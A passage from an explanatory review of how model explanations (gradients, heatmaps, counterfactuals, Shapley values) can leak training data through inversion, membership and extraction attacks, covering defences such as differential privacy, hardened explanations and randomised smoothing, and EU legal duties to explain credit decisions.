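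With the original attack and judge, a formula based on the three earlier defences predicted leakage poorly across the wider set of models, with a pseudo-R² of 0.32 (1 would mean perfect prediction). With the adapted attacks and the adversarially trained judge, the pseudo-R² rose to 0.74. But the formula uses both ordinary accuracy and robustness, so a good fit doesn't show how much either contributes. In the CelebA tests, a defence called RoLSS-SSF held attack accuracy to 4.5% even against the adapted attacks, but the defended model recognised only 42.8% of ordinary test photographs, compared with 84.5% for the undefended model.

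### When an attack finds no gradient

Developers often round a network's numbers, a process called *quantisation*, so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. An 8-bit version allows only 256 values for each number. The rounding turns a smooth slope into a staircase, where the gradient is zero almost everywhere because a tiny step sideways leaves the height unchanged.

In *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, Liu and Zhu (2026) ran PLGMI against 8-bit palmprint recognisers. For one network, the gradient was zero at every step they checked, and for another, the software couldn't compute a gradient. A gradient-based attack gets no useful information from such models, even when the attacker has white-box access.

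Attacks that use only the model's answers still worked. One such attack, RL-MIA, searches for a likeness by trial and error, guided by the model's scores. It succeeded for 54% of people against the original palmprint model, which was 99.0% accurate, and for 26% against a 4-bit version, which was 96.6% accurate. An attack counted as successful if both the target model and a separate classifier recognised the result as the right person. Liu and Zhu designed the 4-bit version to resist inversion, so ordinary rounding may protect less.

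The missing gradient therefore blocks one method but leaves much of the private information recoverable. An attacker could also train an ordinary surrogate on the rounded model's answers and compute gradients on that, or might build a smooth approximation from the rounded parameters. The fall in attack success from 54% to 26% might mean that coarser numbers carry less information about people's palms, or just that the search became harder, and the success rate alone can't show which. The rounded network is as hard to understand as the original, so any protection it offers is unrelated to how well people can understand it.

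### Size, accuracy and overfitting

Readable models are usually smaller than opaque ones and sometimes less accurate, and both differences affect how much they leak about their training data. The 2023 study by Ferry and colleagues partly separates the effects of size and accuracy by comparing trees and rule lists built by greedy algorithms with those built by optimal ones. A greedy algorithm chooses one test at a time and never revises earlier choices, while an optimal one searches for the most accurate model of a given size.

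Optimal models leaked more about their training data than greedily built models of the same size, but they were also much more accurate. At the same accuracy, they leaked less. Ferry and colleagues suggest that greedy algorithms add tests that do little for accuracy but still reveal something about the people whose records they sort. At the same accuracy, optimal models were also often more compact, and so presumably easier to follow, which means the more readable models in that comparison also tended to be more private.

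Overfitting can make a model both harder to read and more revealing. If the bank let its tree grow until each path held a single borrower, the published tree would describe every borrower separately, and few people could follow it. Pruning it back to six paths would make it easier to read and less revealing. But readability doesn't guarantee privacy, because the nearest-neighbour method is easy to explain and stores every training record in full.

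Naretto and colleagues also attacked decision trees trained directly on the private data, which is close to the bank's choice between a tree and a network. On the census data, the attack that uses scores identified 77% of the tree's training records, 67% of the forest's and 53% of the neural network's. With an attack that uses only labels, the forest was the most exposed at 81%, followed by the tree at 70% and the network at 67%. On the bank data, the tree also performed far worse, with an F1 score of 0.35 for the less common class, against 0.77 for the forest and 0.78 for the network. These results don't show that either readable or opaque models are generally safer.

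A fairer test would use models of equal accuracy, trained on the same records, and give the attacker the same access to each. Even then, the best attacks would differ by type of model. A constraint solver can extract almost everything from the counts in a forest, but a neural network has no such counts, and the gradient attacks on networks don't work on trees. If a network leaked less, that might be because it holds less information about individuals, or because nobody has found an equally good attack yet.

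## How much of the leak is due to the explanation itself?

A weak attack can make a model look safe, and using one as a baseline can make an explanation look dangerous. New attacks that exploit explanations usually improve several other things at once, such as the attacker's network, the number of queries and the auxiliary data. If a new attack does better than an older one that had no explanation, the explanation may account for only part of the improvement.

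Oksuz and colleagues call the part that it does deserve *marginal leakage*. It is the attack's success with the explanation minus its success without it, with everything else held fixed:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

Here M is a measure of success, A the attack, o the model's prediction, e the explanation, K what the attacker already knows, and Q the number of queries.

Suppose an old attack recovers the incomes of 30 out of 100 borrowers from the bank's scores. A new attack uses the scores, the Shapley values and a larger network, and recovers 55. When retrained without the Shapley values, the new attack still recovers 50. The larger network therefore accounts for 20 of the 25 additional borrowers, and the marginal leakage from the Shapley values is five.

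How much of the leak is due to the explanation also depends on the attack. The old attack might have recovered 12 more incomes with the same Shapley values, because it made poorer use of the scores. A bank deciding whether to release explanations should therefore compare the best attack that uses them with the best attack that doesn't.

There is little direct evidence on how much the explanation itself contributes to the leak in model inversion. Of the 25 studies in the review, 13 concern model extraction, nine membership inference and only four inversion or attribute inference (one study counts twice). None of the four fully isolates the effect of the explanation. For example, Zhao and colleagues changed the attack network along with the heatmap, and Luo and colleagues did not test an attacker who saw only the predictions. Oksuz and colleagues decline to rank results across papers for reasons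 like these. The larger literature on extraction and membership inference helps somewhat, although it measures different things.

### How to score a membership attack

A membership attack usually gives each record a score, and a higher score means the record is more likely to be in the training data. The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen record from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen record from outside it. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

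A leak can be serious even when the AUC is low. Suppose an attack identifies 1% of the training records with certainty and does no better than chance on the rest. Its AUC is only 0.505, but with 10,000 training records it exposes 100 people. Researchers therefore also report the *true-positive rate* (the share of training records that the attack flags) at a low *false-positive rate* (the share of other records that it wrongly flags). At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, guessing finds 0.1% of the training records and this attack finds about 1.1%.

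The second measure is also more useful for inversion, because an attacker can infer a hidden value by running a membership test on guesses. To find the electrician's income, they could write 50 versions of the record with different incomes and test which one the bank trained on. With a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the test would flag the right income 5% of the time, but it would also flag an average of 0.49 wrong ones, or about ten for every right one.

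This route leads only to training records, so a failed membership attack is no reassurance about query records.

### Gradients and membership

Shokri and colleagues tested whether gradient explanations reveal if a record was in the training data. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the training records, so small changes to one of those records have little effect on the output, and the numbers in its gradient are small. Their attack computes the variance of these numbers and flags the record as a training record if the variance is low.

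The attack worked on records of shoppers' purchases and Texas hospital stays, which have 600 and 6,170 yes/no features. It did no better than guessing on census records, diabetes patients and two sets of small photographs. The census and diabetes models had hardly overfitted, with accuracy on new records within three percentage points of that on training records. The photograph models had overfitted badly, but gradients vary so much from one photograph to the next that their variance was a poor clue.

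The researchers then trained an attack network on the explanation, the prediction and the loss together. The loss measures how wrong the prediction is, and an attacker needs the record's true label to compute it. The combined attack did no better than the strongest of the three inputs alone. The gradient did leak membership, but it added almost nothing for an attacker who already had the loss. It could add much more if a service returns only a label and an explanation.

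When an explanation consists of training records, it causes nearly all of the leak. One method justifies a decision by showing the user the training records that influenced it most. Shokri and colleagues submitted training records to such a service, which returned five records for each. These five included the submitted record for 21% of the census records and 63% of the diabetes patients.

They also designed an attack that chooses its queries to avoid records it has already recovered. From a classifier of dog and fish pictures, it recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 training records (each a list of 2,048 numbers computed from a picture). From the census and diabetes models, which had far fewer features per record, it recovered only 4–5% of the 2,000 records. This attack is inversion in the broad sense because it returns training records exactly, although Oksuz and colleagues count the paper under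 membership inference. No heatmap attack has achieved as complete an inversion.

### Counterfactuals and membership

If training pushes the decision boundary away from the training records, a counterfactual for one of those records should be further away too. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022) built two attacks on this idea in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*. The simpler one flags a record as a training record if the distance to its counterfactual exceeds a threshold. The other trains many models on the attacker's own data to estimate how far away the record's counterfactual usually is when the record is not in the training set, then checks whether the actual distance is unusual. Both need only one counterfactual per record.

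The second attack had the best result, on home-equity loan data with counterfactuals generated by a method called CCHVAE. Its AUC was 0.679, and it found 5.1% of the training records at a false-positive rate of 1%. With the two other counterfactual methods on the same data, its AUC was 0.583 and 0.503. On data from census records and diabetes patients, every combination of attack and method had an AUC between 0.497 and 0.510.

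The theory predicts that counterfactuals for training records will be farther from those records than usual, but the successful attack worked because they were closer. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that this happened because CCHVAE trains a generative model on the data to make its counterfactuals realistic, and such models tend to produce outputs that resemble their training records. If that is right, much of this leak came from the explanation tool rather than the loan model, and a bank could reduce it by changing the tool.

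These attacks did not use the model's scores, while the standard attacks they were compared with used both the scores and the true labels. On artificial data with many features, the counterfactual attack outperformed the standard ones. This shows that a counterfactual can help an attacker more than a score does, but not how much it adds when the attacker has both. Oksuz and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment on brain-wave recordings that comes closer to answering that question. In it, adding counterfactuals to a membership attack raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%.

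### The same attack with the explanation removed

*Please Tell Me More* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most informative test. Its attack uses a heatmap to choose which pixels to alter. It replaces the most important pixels with a blend of their neighbours, a few per cent at a time, and records how the model's confidence falls. It then repeats the process starting with the least important pixels. The model tends to rely more on the key features of images it was trained on, so its confidence in those images should fall faster when those features are replaced. An attack network combines these measurements with the loss.

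On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the attack had an AUC of 0.932 to 0.940, depending on which of seven explanation methods produced the map. Four older attacks without explanations had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.73. The gap is more than 0.2, but the explanations may not account for all of it.

Liu and colleagues then ran their attack without explanations. They divided each image into patches of similar colour and texture and altered some of the patches instead. The table compares the two versions.

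| Images | AUC, no explanation | AUC, with explanation | Found at 0.1% false positives, no explanation | Found at 0.1% false positives, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.935 | 0.932–0.940 | 3.9% | 4.3–5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.683 | 0.702–0.729 | 0.6% | 1.0–1.3% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.804 | 0.820–0.882 | 0.5% | 1.8–2.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.600 | 0.682–0.713 | 0.6% | 0.6–1.4% |

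On CIFAR-100, practically all of the gain in AUC remained without the explanation. Sending many altered copies of each image explains much of it. When Liu and colleagues let two of the older attacks send altered copies as well, their AUCs rose to 0.85 and 0.90. On the other three sets, the explanation did add something, up to about 0.11 on traffic signs. On CINIC-10, it roughly quadrupled the share of training images that the attacker could identify with few false alarms. (The traffic-sign figures in the last two columns are shaky, since the test had only 1,500 images from outside the training set, and 0.1% of those is one or two.)

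Even the comparison with patches isn't perfectly matched, because the patch and pixel methods differ in more than whether they use an explanation. On CIFAR-100, choosing the pixels at random gave an AUC of 0.918, against 0.938 with Grad-CAM. The explanation therefore adds 0.020 compared with random pixels, but only 0.003 compared with patches. An attacker without explanations would presumably use patches, so the smaller figure is the better estimate of how much a service leaks by releasing its maps.

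Liu and colleagues also tested the attack with explanations of a model the attacker had trained. These gave AUCs of 0.915 to 0.931, slightly worse than no explanation. (Oksuz and colleagues quote this range as the attack's main result, although it comes from this side experiment.) Liu and colleagues treat the shortfall as a measure of what accurate explanations leak. But an explanation of the wrong model may itself make the attack less accurate, in which case the shortfall overstates the leak.

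The same problem affects their test of a defence called MemGuard, which adds noise to a model's confidence scores to confuse membership attacks but leaves the explanations unchanged. MemGuard did not stop the attack, which still had an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 with four explanation methods and found 2.3–2.6% of the training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Liu and colleagues and Oksuz and colleagues both conclude that MemGuard failed because it left the explanation maps unprotected. They may be right, but there are no results for the attack without explanations against MemGuard. That attack did almost as well on the undefended model, so it might have withstood the noise too. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether hiding the maps would have helped.

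### Copying a model with fewer queries

Explanations have their clearest effect in model extraction. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, proved how much gradients help in copying a network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = Σ w_i · max(A_i · x, 0)

Each of the h hidden units is either on or off for a given input. The gradient is the sum of w_i A_i over the units that are on, so it stays the same as long as no unit switches. When exactly one unit switches, the gradient changes by plus or minus that unit's w_i A_i. The attacker therefore picks a line through the input space and repeatedly halves an interval on it until two neighbouring points have different gradients. The difference between those gradients gives the unit's weights, apart from the sign. After doing this for every unit, the attacker works out the signs from a few more outputs.

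This takes on the order of h log h queries, where h is the number of hidden units, provided that the units' weights are linearly independent. An attacker who sees only the output needs at least on the order of d × h queries, where d is the number of input features. With 784 pixels and 100 hidden units, the network has 78,500 parameters. Each output is a single number, while each gradient contains 784 numbers.

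Oksuz and colleagues report that, in an experiment on handwritten digits, a copy of a convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. The attacker needed fewer requests but not less information, since ten gradients contain 7,840 numbers. Fewer requests still help the attacker, because a service can count and limit requests, and ten would hardly stand out. For two larger networks, using gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold.

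Counterfactuals also help attackers because they mark points close to the decision boundary. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that uses them to recover decision trees and random forests exactly. They also highlight a study by Yan and colleagues for directly comparing the same extraction method with and without explanations. The explanations improved the copied model's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and up to 9.25 on CIFAR-10.

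Explanations can cut the queries needed to build a surrogate for white-box inversion a hundredfold, but that doesn't mean the inversion recovers a hundred times as much. The strongest attacks that Wen and colleagues tested did worse on a surrogate than on the original model. Even a decision tree recovered exactly from counterfactuals would lack the counts of training records that make published trees and forests so revealing.

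### Does more explanation mean more leakage?

Several results fit the rule that more detailed explanations leak more information. Zhao and colleagues' attack worked better with heatmaps for all six emotions than with only one, and a more varied set of counterfactuals makes a model easier to copy.

Other results don't fit. MEGEX, an extraction attack by Miura and colleagues, uses plain gradients to make a good copy of a model with an eighth of the queries an earlier method needed. They also tried two processed versions of the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, which makes the map easier for people to read. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the processed gradients helped with pictures of clothing and house numbers but were less effective on CIFAR-10.

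SmoothGrad also gave opposite results in two membership studies. Shokri and colleagues did no better than guessing with it, while Liu and colleagues identified more training images with it than with any other method on CIFAR-100. Shokri and colleagues tried to infer membership from the explanation's values, where SmoothGrad's averaging may have removed the signal, whereas Liu and colleagues only needed to know which pixels mattered.

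Liu and colleagues suggest that more accurate explanations leak more, because the methods that best identified the important pixels also gave the best attacks. The CIFAR-100 results are thin support for a general trade-off between explanation accuracy and privacy, because the ranking of methods depends on the metric. SmoothGrad had the highest true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives (5.2%) and VarGrad and LIME had the lowest (4.3%), which fits the claim. But VarGrad and LIME had the highest AUC, and all seven methods were within 0.008 of one another on that metric.

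Oksuz and colleagues conclude more narrowly that extra detail increases the risk when it preserves the information an attack uses. This seems right, but it is hard to apply in advance because a bank can't anticipate every attack. *DeepLeak* (2026), which covers 15 explanation methods, offers a more practical guide for membership inference. Oksuz and colleagues report that an explanation's sensitivity and sparsity predicted leakage better than the type of method did.

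### An experiment for inversion

Oksuz and colleagues call for experiments that change only the explanation and keep the target model, the attacker's knowledge, the attack and the query budget the same. To test model inversion, one group of attackers could receive only labels, a second group could receive scores, and other groups could receive scores with a heatmap, Shapley values or a counterfactual. Every group would try to recover the same people's data.

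Keeping the attack fixed is difficult because a network built to take heatmaps as input may be unfairly handicapped when the heatmap is removed. One remedy is to train the comparison network with a dummy heatmap of the same size, taken from someone else's photograph. Both networks would then have the same structure, and the comparison network would learn to ignore the dummy. The experiment should also use the best of several attacks for each condition, with equal time to tune them, since real attackers would also choose the attack that works best.

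For an attacker who already holds a record and can see the model's scores, a released LIME explanation only saves the queries needed to compute it. An attacker trying to reconstruct a stranger's record can't compute the explanation, because LIME needs that record as its starting point. The experiment should therefore test training records and query records separately, and its query budget should count both the requests and the model evaluations behind each explanation.

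The study would also have to be large. If attack accuracy is 10% without the explanation and 13% with it, researchers would need roughly 1,800 reconstructions in each group to detect the difference reliably, or fewer if they compare results with and without the explanation for the same people. When the attack reconstructs faces, people should judge at least some of the likenesses. For tabular data, the baseline should include an attacker who guesses the hidden value from the person's other known attributes. Individual results matter as well as averages, because an explanation that adds almost nothing for most people could still expose a few of them completely.

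## How can decisions be explained without exposing data?

If an organisation releases no explanations, attackers can't use them to extract data. But in the European Union, a bank that lets a model reject applicants often has to tell them why. The law also requires the bank to protect personal data, so it needs explanations that help applicants while revealing as little as possible that an attacker could use.

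### The duty to explain

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people contest decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect them, such as refusing a loan. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions.

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 on how automated decisions must be explained. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer a poor risk. The court held that the customer had a right to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in their data would have led to a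 different result.

That is close to a counterfactual explanation, which is also very useful to someone copying a model. But the ruling doesn't require the bank to disclose exact Shapley values, gradients or the model's parameters. Under the ruling, if an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, the company must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing rights, instead of simply refusing.

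Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, unless other EU law already gives the same right. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also applies when a person makes the decision using the system's output.

It is less clear when people can start using this right. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Goodwin's law firm briefing *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* states that the new date concerns sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. However, the postponed sections include the rules that decide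 which systems count as high-risk, so a lender could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027. Relying on that argument would be risky, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns against assuming a blanket extension. The GDPR applies regardless of these dates.

### The duty to protect

The GDPR also requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it (Article 5), and to secure it in proportion to the risk (Article 32). An explanation of why a named applicant was rejected is personal data, so these duties apply to it.

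EU data-protection rules cover the model itself unless it is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, set out a test for anonymity in its Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data of people in the training set from the model, or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. The owner has to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. The Board points out that a model's parameters can absorb personal data even if the model was never meant to reveal it, and it lists model inversion among the attacks an owner could test against.

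When a service returns explanations with its predictions, outsiders who query it get both. An owner who tests the model with explanations switched off is therefore testing a different system from the one outsiders use. The Board's test covers only the people in the training data, so a model could pass it and still produce decision letters that expose new applicants.

### Five routes to an explanation

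Oksuz and colleagues identify five ways an attacker can get an explanation. The table shows how each could happen at the bank and lists the main defences against it.

| Route | Example | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| The service returns it | An outsider submits invented applications and reads the reasons | Altered or shorter explanations, query limits |
| The attacker derives it | An outsider runs LIME on the bank's scores or trains a surrogate | Coarser or more stable predictions |
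| Someone else's report leaks | A thief steals an applicant's decision letter | Controls on storage and sharing |
| The attacker has insider access | An employee computes gradients from the parameters | Restricted access to the model and training data |
| The owner publishes a readable surrogate | Anyone can download a tree that imitates the model | Privacy tests before release |

Altering the explanation also helps when a report leaks, as long as the bank stores and sends only the altered version. It doesn't help against an employee who can compute an unaltered explanation, or an outsider who can work one out from the scores.

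The bank can't recall a published surrogate, so it should run known attacks on it before anyone else has a copy.

Researchers also need to test a defence against an *adaptive* attacker, who knows about the defence and changes the attack to get round it. Some defences against inversion looked much weaker once Smith and colleagues adjusted the attack. Oksuz and colleagues complain that researchers often test altered explanations only against an attacker who does not adapt.

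### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy can protect past borrowers on any of the five routes. The usual method is called DP-SGD. At each step of training, the computer works out how each record would change the model's parameters, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total:

total change = Σ gᵢ · min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖) + noise

Here gᵢ is the change computed from record i, and C is the maximum size allowed. No record can shift the total by more than C, and the noise is large enough to hide a shift of that size.

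The result is a limit on every possible attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. For membership inference, it is

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

where δ is a very small allowance. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and ε = 2, an attacker can find at most about 0.7% of the training records. At ε = 8, the formula gives 298%, which is no limit at all. A model trained with ε = 8 may still resist the attacks that researchers have tried, but the guarantee doesn't ensure it.

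Explanations computed only from a privately trained model keep its privacy guarantee, but many explanation methods also use other records, such as the reference borrowers in a Shapley calculation. Oksuz and colleagues credit Patel and colleagues with pointing out that private training may not cover them, so these records need separate protection. A surrogate that TREPAN fits to the original training records also needs separate protection.

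A differential privacy guarantee usually applies to each record rather than each person. If a face recogniser trains on 30 photographs of somebody with ε = 1 per photograph, the guarantee for all 30 weakens to ε = 30. This matters for model inversion because the likeness it produces may draw on all of them.

None of this protects new applicants, whose data reaches the explanation through their own forms.

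In *DeepLeak*, private training with ε between 8 and 10 made image classifiers 2.5% to 10% less useful. Oksuz and colleagues report that private training also substantially damaged the explanations in experiments by Liu and colleagues. It can also move the model's decision boundary, and applicants may then get worse advice from counterfactuals.

### Heatmaps trained to resist inversion

Another approach is to change the explanation and leave the model alone, but a simple disturbance may achieve little. Oksuz and colleagues cite an experiment in which disturbing the heatmaps this way changed the accuracy of copied models by at most 0.65 percentage points.

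Jeong and colleagues therefore train a neural network to choose the disturbance. It competes with a second network that plays the attacker. The attacking network A tries to rebuild each photograph x from the model's scores f(x) and the heatmap, and practises on both original and altered maps. The defending network turns the original map e into an altered map ê, and training minimises

(e − ê)² − λ · (x − A(ê, f(x)))²

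averaged over pixels and photographs. The first term keeps the altered map close to the original. The second rewards the defending network when the attacker's picture is wrong. The weight λ was 500 for faces. The two networks take turns to improve, and after training the owner discards the attacker and uses the defending network to alter every map before releasing it.

The table shows attack accuracy on CelebA faces. An attacker with no map reached 2.2% accuracy. The random noise was about as large as the trained network's changes.

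| Map | Original map | Random noise | Trained network | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.5% | 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM | 11.0% | 8.6% | 4.5% | 0.78 |
| LRP | 21.5% | 15.6% | 3.3% | 0.67 |

The altered gradient maps helped the attacker only slightly more than no map would. Random noise of the same size protected the data much less, so the protection depends on where the changes fall.

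The test was also fairer than most because Jeong and colleagues trained a new attack network on the altered maps for each defence, as a real attacker would. Requesting the same map many times and averaging the results wouldn't help an attacker, because the defending network makes the same changes each time. However, the attackers all used the same kind of network, and nobody seems to have tried a modern image generator against the altered maps.

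When the attacker trained on FaceScrub photographs, the defence cut the accuracy of attacks using LRP maps from 20.9% to 0.1%, which seems to overstate the protection. The same attacker reached 1.7% using the scores alone, so the altered map was misleading the attack network. A sensible attacker would ignore the map, so the defence can't really reduce the risk below 1.7%.

The model's predictions stay exactly as accurate as before, but the explanation becomes less faithful to the original. To measure this change, Jeong and colleagues multiplied each photograph by its original map and by its altered map, then compared how the target network represented the two results. The last column of the table gives this similarity, which would be 1 for identical maps. It was at least 0.87 on the three other sets of images. The model's owner can choose how much to alter the maps. In one test on faces,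 allowing eight times as much distortion lowered the similarity from 0.85 to 0.63.

Jeong and colleagues conclude that the maps largely keep their function. But it's hard to tell from a network's internal measurements whether a driver could still use the map to dispute a rating, and a test with people would be better evidence. There may also be a legal problem, because the Court of Justice asked for the principles *actually applied*, and a map that the owner has deliberately altered could point to the wrong part of the photograph.

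The defence also does nothing about surrogate explanations, which the attacker makes without the owner's map.

### Clipping, masking and adding noise

*DeepLeak* uses simpler changes to protect training records from membership inference. It reduces very large values to a maximum (*clipping*), sets weak values to zero (*masking*), and then adds a little random noise to what remains.

Suppose the bank applied this to Shapley values of −0.30 for debts, −0.17 for the missed payment, +0.05 for income and 0 for the job. Clipping at 0.20 changes the first value to −0.20. Masking values below 0.10 in magnitude sets the income value to 0. After adding noise, the letter might show −0.18, −0.19, +0.02 and −0.01. The debts and the missed payment are still the two main reasons, but their order has switched, so the applicant might worry more about the missed payment than the debts.

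The researchers applied these three steps to five methods that have no settings of their own, such as plain gradient maps. For the other ten, they searched for safer settings. On images, for example, SHAP and LIME group pixels into patches and score each patch. Using fewer patches leaked less but made the explanation coarser.

To measure the leak, they built an attack that uses only the explanation. They report that it revealed up to 74.9% more than earlier work had. However, on CIFAR-100, the attack by Liu and colleagues, which also uses the model's predictions, found more training images for five of the seven methods compared.

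The table shows the share of training images that the attack found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Random guessing would find 0.1%. The "hardened" results use the changes from *DeepLeak*, and the "private" results use differentially private training instead.

| Explanation | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, hardened | CIFAR-10, private | Traffic signs, default | Traffic signs, hardened | Traffic signs, private |
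|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 10.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 43.5% | 15.9% | 0.4% |
| SHAP | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.8% | 0.3% | 8.2% |
| LIME | 10.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.1% | 18.5% |
| ProtoDash | 14.9% | 0.0% | 13.8% | 53.0% | 0.0% | 14.2% |

In the headline result, hardening cut leakage by between 46.5% and 95% and reduced the explanations' utility by no more than 3.3% on average. The detailed results give leakage reductions from 54% to 100%, so the headline range must summarise them in some other way. The 3.3% average covers only the eight cases, out of 45, in which utility fell, and the largest loss was 8.4%.

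"Utility" here means stability, or how little the explanation changes when the image changes slightly. Stability is a poor guide to usefulness, because a service that returned the same blank map for every image would get a perfect score. Adding noise to gradient maps of traffic signs even improved their score by 88%. So the experiments don't show how much less helpful the hardened explanations are to people.

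ProtoDash explains a decision by showing similar examples from a dataset. On CIFAR-10, private training barely reduced its leakage, perhaps because the examples themselves help the attacker and training the model privately doesn't protect them. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM++, the figures in *DeepLeak* show that private training leaks less than the paper's own method on all three image datasets, although the paper claims its method does better.

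The true reductions may be smaller. The researchers ran the attack with 20 random starting points and hardened the three runs in which it had worked best, so the "before" figures are unusually high. They then chose the settings that did best against that same attack. In describing the procedure, they don't mention retraining the attack on hardened explanations, which Jeong and colleagues did. Several of the hardened results are 0.0%, which is worse than guessing. This could be chance, or the changes may have confused an attack trained on ordinary explanations. An adaptive attacker might regain some of the attack's original success.

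The attack may also be partly detecting the kind of image rather than whether the image was in the training set. In the first version, the attacker practised on training images and outside images of the same kind, and found at most 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The attack became much stronger when the attacker practised on outside images of a different kind. If the outside images in the final test were also of a different kind, this difference could explain part of the attack's success.

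Random noise is also weaker if the service generates new noise for each request, because someone who asks for the same explanation 100 times and averages the answers reduces the noise to a tenth. The bank can prevent this by saving the altered explanation and returning the same one every time. Noise protects better against a leaked letter than against repeated queries, because a thief with only one letter has nothing to average.

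*DeepLeak* tested only membership inference on images, so a bank can't use its results to judge whether clipped Shapley values would stop someone from working out an applicant's income.

### Decisions that ignore small differences

An attacker who sees only "approved" or "declined" can still learn a lot by finding where the answer changes. In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to stop this by making the model give the same answer to every input close to the one submitted.

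They use a method called *randomised smoothing*. The service makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. If the most common answer has a probability of at least p_A and no other answer has more than p_B, then the answer is the same for every input within a distance

R = (σ / 2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

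Suppose the bank measures income in units of £15,000 and uses σ = 0.5. If the model would decline at least 90% of the noisy copies of an application and approve at most 10%, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64, or about £9,600. An attacker who knows everything else on the form and sees "declined" can't tell the applicant's real income from any other income within £9,600 of it.

The service has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance α of failing. Jin and colleagues prove that an attacker guessing which of two such inputs produced the answer will be right at most 50% + α/2 of the time, or 50.5% when α = 1%.

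They tested the method on a face recogniser against BREP-MI, an inversion attack that uses only labels. The attack succeeded for 73 of 100 people when the recogniser had no defence, so hiding the scores was not enough to stop it. The table compares smoothing with private training and with *randomised response*, in which the service sometimes returns a random wrong label.

| Defence | Model accuracy | Attack success |
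|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |
| Private training, least noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| Private training, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| Randomised response | 95.4% | 71% |

The strongest smoothing, with σ = 0.10, reduced the attack's success to 4%. The paper doesn't report the model's accuracy at that setting, but it had already fallen to 81.6% with less noise. These results used 100 noisy copies per query, so each answer took about 100 times as much computation. With only ten copies at σ = 0.08, accuracy was lower, at 78.3%, and the attack succeeded more often, at 12%.

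Smoothing looks much better than private training here, but the comparison may be unfair. The undefended recogniser labelled all 1,000 test photographs correctly, which is suspiciously good for faces and suggests that it may have trained on them. If so, the test penalises private training for preventing memorisation, which is its purpose. The private training was also very weak, with ε between about 3 million and 115 million, so its formal guarantee was meaningless and any protection it gave was a side effect.

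The benefit was smaller for attribute inference. Jin and colleagues trained a model on medical insurance records and had an attacker infer people's ages from a "high-risk" label and the rest of the record. Without smoothing, the attacker could narrow the age to a median range of 23.5 years. With the strongest smoothing, the median range grew to 30.0 years and the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 84.2%.

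Jin and colleagues ran BREP-MI with its recommended settings and did not report a version adapted to smoothing. An adaptive attacker could start with changes to the face large enough to cross the zone in which the answer stays the same. The proof still holds for two inputs inside that zone, but inversion can succeed without distinguishing such inputs. The face experiment also returned an answer to every query without checking whether the guarantee held, so its results are measurements, not guaranteed limits.

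Smoothing does not stop people from copying the model either. In a separate test with photographs of objects, the copies got worse mainly when the original model did. An attacker could therefore copy the smoothed recogniser and run a white-box inversion on the copy, but nobody has reported how well that works.

For a bank that has to give reasons, the most important limitation is that the guarantee covers only the decision. Two applicants whose incomes differ by £5,000 might both be declined but have different Shapley values. A letter that includes those values restores the detail that smoothing removed.

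### Giving shorter explanations

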